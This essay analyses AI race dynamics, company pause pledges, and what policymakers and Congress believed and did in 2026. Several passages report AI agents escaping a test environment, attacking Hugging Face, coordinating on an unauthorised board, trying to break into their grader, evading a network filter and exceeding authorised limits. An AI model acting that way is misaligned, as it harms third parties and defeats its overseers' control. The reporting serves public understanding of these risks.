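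Some company statements sound like this version of the game. At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he said, adding that the necessary coordination was hard, according to a transcript published by Shapira in *Special Report*. Lawfare also quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. These promises are weak evidence because the companies give nothing up until somebody meets the condition, but they are what we would expect from companies in an assurance game.

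Two companies can each believe they are more careful than the other, and each then joins the race to protect the world from its rival. At most one of them can be right, but outsiders have no good way to tell which, and the companies are poorly placed to judge themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company wants a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices put pressure on rivals to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

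Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works overall. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to better practices. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still partly works for a company that is not in the lead. Whether Anthropic reduces the risk depends on whether its effect on rivals' practices outweighs its effect on their speed. Better practices at rival companies are fairly easy to observe, but nobody can observe how fast those companies would have moved without Anthropic.

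### The pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic set limits for itself and promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In February 2026, it loosened this promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained the change by saying that policy had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

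An unconditional promise to pause leaves a company with the worst payoff in the two-company game if its rival keeps racing. But a company far ahead of the others can stop for a while and still be in front when it starts again. Anthropic's new condition therefore keeps the promise for that situation, where a pause would hurt the company least. In the explanation Bloomberg reported, the company said that its surroundings had changed and did not say that the danger had become smaller. An incentive gap would lead a company to give this kind of explanation.

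Anthropic was not the only company to do this. The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when to treat their models with caution, then moved them as competition grew. If so, the cause is more likely something the companies share than any one chief executive's character.

In June, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers could decide together when to slow down or pause AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that this would be difficult because companies can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. They added that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever carries on could take the lead. Any system would therefore need checks, probably including inspections by rival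 companies.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it would probably never take. He called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric timed to help Anthropic's share sale. He was right that it was "cost-free" at that point, since Anthropic had not offered to slow down on its own.

### The July attack and the pauses that followed

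In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 1,200 of them escaped from their closed test environment. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system grading them. About 95% of the agents were running an internal OpenAI research model. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight considers this the first confirmed case of a leading AI developer losing control of its own model in a formal test.

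The July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it was not unique, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. AI systems from several companies have attacked third parties, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model. In one case, an Anthropic model broke into another company's systems because it wrongly believed it was in a simulation. The article finds OpenAI's case more alarming because its model knew what it was doing.

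OpenAI then stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. For two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which in late July had disclosed attacks by its own models, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

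OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past a network filter during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

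None of this should happen in the two-company game at C = 20, where a company never slows down alone. One explanation is that the attack changed the companies' beliefs and moved them closer to a threshold. Another is that much of the danger was to the companies themselves. A developer whose agents break into another firm's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, and a model that ignores its limits is a bad product. OpenAI would have had reasons to fix these problems even with no rivals and no concern for the rest of the world.

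The pauses were also mostly partial and, where their length is known, short. In the game, a company can only race or pace, but a real company can stop for two weeks and lose very little of its lead. Shelving a flagship model probably cost OpenAI more, because it delayed revenue. It did not necessarily slow the development of later models, though, since a company can keep using an unreleased model in research. The events of 2026 show that companies can stop alone when the danger is immediate and people can trace it to them. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a risk it shares with everyone.

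### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

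Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

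Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Outside evaluators may be inconvenient, but they do not give a competitor the lead, and in an assurance game they could give each company the proof it needs that the others are cooperating. A limit on progress threatens a company's lead, and Amodei made that step depend on his rivals.

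Those rivals replied quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, a step Anthropic had already taken. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the plan the right path, according to The Business Times. But neither Altman nor Musk offered to slow down first, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed the plan.

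Others suspected the leading companies of acting in their own interest. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He saw their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. Huamani and Chan agree that the companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. They add that competition has driven some of the progress, with the support of a White House that does not want to lose its advantage over China.

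The rewards for staying ahead are very large. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history. OpenAI had been preparing its own sale but said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

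In the two-company game, a company's incentive to race depends on how much more it gains by leading than by keeping level or falling behind. Total revenue doesn't measure this difference, since a growing market could support several rich companies, and the second-best model may still sell well. But investors who pay for expected growth give a company another reason not to fall behind. Holland & Knight also lists directors' legal duties to their company among the risks to consider before joining a pacing agreement.

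The strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation came after the share sale. UA.News reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building a large language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require better safeguards and alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had caused the delay. He said it had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

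If the report is accurate, Anthropic's six-week delay is more than the talk Marcus described in June, which required no sacrifice. The sacrifice is still limited, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, though Amodei says by no means all of it. Anthropic has also just raised $81.3 billion, and a company can accept a delay more easily then than when it is about to ask investors for money. Amodei may have waited for that reason, or the safety work may have come due in November.

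A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. OpenAI could accept a limit on future systems without changing what it does now, so a delay to its own next training run would be better evidence of whether the two companies can slow each other down.

### Whether one company could stop alone

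In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume and asks what exactly makes it hard in practice. An ordinary person obviously faces obstacles, but she points out that four of the people apparently caught up in the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

One obstacle is US competition law, which could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Holland & Knight say the existing exemptions offer only partial protection, and Amodei says the companies need at least a waiver before they can slow down together. This answers critics who ask why the companies don't make a deal, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because a company can stop training on its own without an agreement.

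The case against stopping alone comes largely from people outside the companies. The blogger Scott Alexander makes it in detail in *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz summarises the argument before attacking it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on companies that take alignment seriously staying at the frontier. If advocates persuade those companies to stop, and their most worried employees to resign, the least worried people will build superintelligence.

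The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), saying that Alexander argues against an unnecessarily crude kind of pause. Irving proposes that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival, and adapt the definition as others joined.

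Irving also argues that getting a company to promise "we will pause if you do" is not necessarily easier than getting it to pause. A company that makes this promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Under his own plan, the company would also eventually have to judge whether others had followed, but only after it had stopped.

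A trial pause makes more sense if the two companies play the game many times and can see each other's last move. Suppose that C = 20 and both are racing, so each gets 1 per round. A company that paces for one round while its rival races gets −2, 3 less than before. If the rival then starts pacing too, the company gets 4.6 per round, 3.6 more than when both raced. With ten rounds left after the trial, the trial is worth making if the chance that the rival will pace in all ten is more than one in 12. The rival would also have a reason to keep pacing. It could gain an extra 3.4 by racing for one round, but it would lose 3.6 in every following round if the first company went back to racing.

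All this depends on having later rounds. A company that expects AI to start improving itself soon may think a lead of a few weeks will decide everything, leaving no time to respond to a rival that cheats. Fear of an intelligence explosion therefore makes a pause more attractive but harder to trust. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually should worry less about losing a few weeks, but may see less need to pause.

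Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's plan in some ways. The company chose it alone, set its own terms, and gave the affected staff other work. But the delay covers only one stage of training for one model. According to UA.News, any extension depends on Anthropic's progress on security, not on what rivals do, so the delay is more a test of whether Anthropic can slow down than of whether others will follow.

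Amodei makes the companies' case in his November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He takes this view because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the point about authoritarian states concerns coordination. A short pause that ends if nobody follows would give those states less time to catch up than a permanent one. The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would be reasons to continue even if every rival stopped. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined.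 If Amodei thinks it would, the race is what keeps him from stopping. If he does not, even a perfect agreement between companies would not persuade him to stop, and the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and what its benefits are worth.

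## What policymakers and national leaders believe

A government can slow all competing AI companies at once, which no single company can do. Whether it tries depends partly on what its policymakers believe. Their beliefs are harder to find out than researchers' beliefs, because politicians rarely answer surveys and choose their public words with voters, investors and rival governments in mind. The most detailed evidence comes from people who work on national security.

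### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Most of them (87%) had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals and people who had held senior posts in the White House, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

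The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (for artificial superintelligence) as AI that significantly surpasses people in all of them. Of the respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median best guess for the transition from AGI-like to ASI-like systems was 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen.

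The middle estimates from AI Impacts (2042) and the Forecasting Research Institute (2050) are later. The definitions differ, but the practitioners' timelines seem closer to those of AI company heads than to those of published researchers.

The survey also asked how likely several bad outcomes were.

| Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more |
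| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 26% gave 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction | 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

The 33% and the 10% from AI Impacts' median respondent come from different questions, so they don't show that security officials are three times as worried as researchers. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no deadline. The phrase "outside human control" in the other question sets no minimum harm and doesn't require the loss of control to be permanent. A single agent that escapes for a weekend might count. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably escaped in this way, so the event may already have happened.

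Most of the practitioners thought extinction very unlikely, which shows how different the two outcomes are. Even their extinction figure doesn't match AI Impacts' question, because the figure covers only 50 years and leaves out a future in which people survive without any power. The two surveys therefore can't show which group is more worried about the worst outcomes, but they do show that anyone who quotes the 33% as the chance of doom has misread it.

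Respondents' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more. Tkeshelashvili's own data don't support her statement at the launch event, reported in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

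### How much risk the practitioners would accept

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked what probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

In the most quoted result, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Comparing each person's estimate with their own limit is a good method because nobody else has to decide how much risk is too much. However, only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people. Respondents chose ranges such as "1% to under 5%", and 16% of the 56 chose the same range both times, so their estimates could be above or below their limits. Only 45%, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was too high. The claim in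 an appendix heading that "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold is therefore wrong.

Still, a strikingly large number of people with security careers think their country is running a risk they find unacceptable. That doesn't necessarily mean they want to stop. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety or strongly preferred it, and 29% leaned towards speed. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were similarly divided about the pace of progress. Asked which kind of AI to prioritise, only 10% of the practitioners chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind frontier developers are trying to build.

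They worried more about misuse than about loss of control. When they ranked the threats from AI to US national security, 72% put hostile misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. People gradually handing decisions over to AI came joint third, at 39%. Ordinary AI researchers also worry more about how people will use AI than about what it will do by itself.

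### Whose views the survey represents

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. They add that all respondents were in the United States, that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and that 16 people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound responsible.

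The respondents' familiarity with AI is the main reason not to take them as typical officials. Some 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy at some level, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. They resemble the specialists in the MIT Delphi study more than an average civil servant. (They also received $150 each, which is unlikely to have attracted many retired generals on its own.)

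The think tank ran the survey as part of a project supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. In 2025, the non-profit published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in asking such questions carefully. As with AI Impacts, any influence from supporters is more likely to show in the choice of questions.

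The fieldwork ended just before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the respondents' fears can't be a reaction to that news. Officials may well be more worried now.

The respondents' opinions of their colleagues may be better evidence about the rest of the government than their own forecasts are. An open question asked what the US national security community fails to understand about AI, and the most common answer was that it underestimates the speed of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. This supports the claim that governments lag, but enthusiasts for a subject usually judge everyone else this way. Other respondents said the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others, and one said that leaders had focused so much on risk that it held back innovation.

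### Surveys of legislators and local officials

Surveys of less specialised politicians are older and cover more ordinary harms. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. Only 129 legislative offices took part, about 2%, but they came from 44 states and roughly matched state legislators overall, with Republicans slightly overrepresented. The survey and case studies of laws in three states indicated broad support in both parties for acting on AI, including for some kinds of regulation that might have been expected to divide them. Jacobson and colleagues think the parties agreed partly because AI was not yet associated with either of them, and that this agreement has since weakened.

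*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and cities in 2022 (524 respondents) and 2023 (504 respondents). Officials' opinions changed a great deal between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
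| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Most of these officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), spread more misinformation (69%) and weaken data security (64%) by 2050. The main results do not include extinction or loss of control. The officials' worries are similar to those of the AI researchers in the University College London survey, but the officials are far more pessimistic overall. In 2023, more than half of them expected AI to do more harm than good over the century.

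Democratic and Republican officials had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more strongly. Legislators who share a belief about AI can still vote differently because they disagree about how much government should do, so advocates who convince a politician that a danger is real may not win their vote.

Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did, and that 57% did not expect to have to make any within a few years. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI, and neither covers members of Congress. The rise in support for regulation is useful mainly as evidence that politicians' opinions can change quickly when the technology becomes visible. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but they think further jumps are likely as AI advances.

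### The signatures of British parliamentarians

In the United Kingdom, the campaign group ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement on superintelligence, and the signatures give a rough count of those who are worried. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. When the campaign began in December 2024, by the same account, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the piece, and they declare the conflict of interest.

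The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian could sign all of this while thinking extinction very unlikely. Signing does show a willingness to be publicly associated with concern about extinction, which may take more courage for a politician than holding that concern privately.

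Roughly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. This suggests many had never considered the question, rather than rejected it, although politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more open to persuasion. The other 91% of parliamentarians can't be counted as disbelievers, since many have not met the campaigners.

A few have gone further than signing. The opening speaker in a January 2026 House of Lords debate urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared that only about five years remained (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*), so it is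 better evidence of Sobel's views than of what Parliament will do.

### What American leaders say

President Trump began with a light approach to regulation so that the United States could beat China on AI. By May 2026 he was considering government oversight of new models, according to the Miami Herald, citing the *New York Times*. In September, after Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack had put the dangers of AI in the news, Trump largely dismissed such concerns and repeated that the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

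The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, and that any regulation would have to be a partnership with the industry. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported both remarks as dismissals of the risk.

Neither Johnson's statement nor Trump's clearly shows that he doubts the risk. Johnson was talking about who understands the technology, and someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could say the same. In the terms used earlier, he was describing a capacity gap, perhaps as an excuse. In his post, Trump accepts that AI needs some control and claims he can provide it. His argument about China is a reason not to slow down however dangerous AI is, and it reflects the same kind of incentive that companies have when they point to their rivals. But these statements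 don't prove that either man privately takes the risk seriously.

Two days after Trump's post, ten members of the House, including three Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking them to "urgently advance legislation" on AI. Led by the Democrat Don Beyer, they cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that AI already had serious implications for the economy and national security. Earlier that month, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had called the recent incidents a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) warned that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't stop their models from going rogue.

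These legislators believe in loss of control, at least in a form that has already happened. They describe it as a threat to computer systems and public safety rather than to human survival. That may be all they believe, or they may believe more and say only what they think colleagues and voters will accept.

Democrats hold different positions on AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, proposed a framework for AI legislation, which Hatz and colleagues describe as part of an emerging bipartisan effort. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new AI data centres so that democracy could catch up with the technology. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, has encouraged companies such as Amazon to build data centres in his state, though he has since asked developers to supply their own energy.

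### What other governments say

China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. It warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. Since then, no major government can plausibly claim that it was not warned. But officials negotiate such texts line by line, and a government can endorse one without its leader having read it.

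British ministers have since used a standard answer. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Five weeks later, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the Commons almost the same sentence about AGI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The repetition shows that this is the department's agreed position. It contains no probability or date, so a minister who put the risk at 50% and one who put it at 0.1% could both give the same answer.

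China's position is harder to judge from outside. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could reflect doubt about superintelligence or a preference for a broader agenda. Their agreement to talk suggests that both governments see some danger in AI that neither can handle alone.

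Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made an unusually specific forecast at the EU's budget conference in May 2025. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. Most researchers would have considered that far too soon.

### Too little belief in the companies' claims, or too much

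Von der Leyen's forecast fits the complaint that politicians believe whatever AI companies tell them, rather than the opposite complaint that they fail to take AI seriously.

For the first complaint, the best-known evidence about Congress is thin. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an AI policy adviser whom the two know but do not name. In June 2025, the adviser said that Congress, with some important exceptions, generally didn't seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This is one person's impression, passed on by two committed advocates, and it predates the events of 2026, but it is consistent with the political-will essay's low count of members who had discussed the subject in public.

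Yudkowsky and Soares say they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. Their example from industry is Pichai's hope that humanity will rally as the risk grows. Johnson's remark about Congress, made more than a year later, is an equally good example from government. If each group expects the other to deal with the danger, neither will act, even if both sincerely believe in it.

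Salvaggio (2025) argues in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that policymakers eager for a solution to hard problems accept the companies' promises of AGI, and that this harms the public. He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He also objects that the term has no settled meaning. In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, shifted between describing AGI as AI that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer and as "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems".

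The survey supports Salvaggio's title less than it appears to, because the question was whether one method would succeed, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher who doubts that method might still expect AGI soon from another. The forecasts from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute fit his claim better, since the middle estimate in both puts AGI well over a decade away. But those experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, so a politician who expects AGI sooner than they do has not necessarily been misled. Salvaggio also offers little direct evidence of what policymakers believe, beyond the interview with someone who had already left office.

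The national security survey supports part of his complaint. Its respondents expected AGI sooner than most researchers do, though some suspected that such beliefs come from the industry and accused AI companies of manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment".

Both complaints could be true, either of different people, such as a White House adviser who believes the companies and a senator who does not, or of the same person. A politician may accept the companies' claim that AI will bring enormous wealth and military power, and conclude that the country must beat China to it, without accepting their warning that it might escape everyone's control. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something similar when they write that politicians who talk of winning the race may be imagining a race to better chatbots.

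These remedies conflict, however. Salvaggio wants policymakers to be more sceptical of claims about AGI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want them to take those claims much more seriously. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. On that view, a minister who becomes convinced that AGI is close may decide to subsidise it.

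Expecting AGI soon doesn't necessarily lead people to want to prioritize it. The 111 practitioners' median forecast put AGI only six years away, but just one in ten wanted the country to give priority to highly autonomous, general-purpose AI. However, these are people whose job is to look for threats, and a minister responsible for economic growth might react very differently to the same forecast.

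## What holds governments back from acting

In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action on AI. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Some members don't believe the warnings, but that doesn't explain why those who do achieved so little. A government may also lack the expertise to act, fear that China will take the lead, see little political reward in regulating, or fail to agree on what to do. Congress's record that autumn gives some evidence on all four causes.

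### Congress from September to December 2026

Members of Congress began calling for action after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Within three days, dozens had done so, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). One of the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session.

Other members wrote letters. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes two that senators sent to OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked about the July attack on Hugging Face, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate. Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows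 as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Beyer's letter from ten House members followed on 16 September. These letters put pressure on their recipients but can't compel a company to answer or a Speaker to hold a vote.

The House had only four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort on AI. He suggested that Congress meet with the heads of the AI companies instead.

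In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a senator objects. His bill would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had meanwhile been writing a bill on catastrophic risks. On 29 September, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

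That same day, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia that calls for companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditors would face some embarrassment but no fine, so the accord does little to change the incentives to race.

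The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets in January.

Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly assess the causes of AI incidents. Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China drew much of the attention in November. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become part of a final law.

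### Missing expertise and missing procedures

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 national security practitioners to name the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. The most common answers were the speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). All three concern how institutions work, so better technology alone would not close them.

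In their written answers, some practitioners complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government has too few people with the right skills. An agency without its own experts has to ask the companies trying to sell it AI systems what those systems can do. Respondents worried that officials can't separate "promotional hype from technical reality", and that companies could use this ignorance to shape policy for their own profit.

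Several also said that the government can't test AI systems independently, has invested too little in testing for years, and has no reliable way to measure what frontier models can do. Yet when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the practitioners which measures would best reduce catastrophic risks, testing and evaluation came first. (The report gives the share who rated it effective as 79% in one place and 74% in another.)

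The most worrying claim in the survey is that the government has no procedure for acting on a sign that AI is escaping control. If an evaluator found a model copying itself onto outside servers, for example, there would be no rule for how serious this has to be before somebody must act, or for who must act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their summary that respondents "were clear" about this, but their detailed findings are more modest. The claim comes from written answers that nobody counted, and it seems to have come up about as often as worries about misalignment, which the report attributes to a "smaller but insistent group". One of the supporting quotations is a complaint about a lack of guidelines for using AI, which is a different problem from having no emergency plan.

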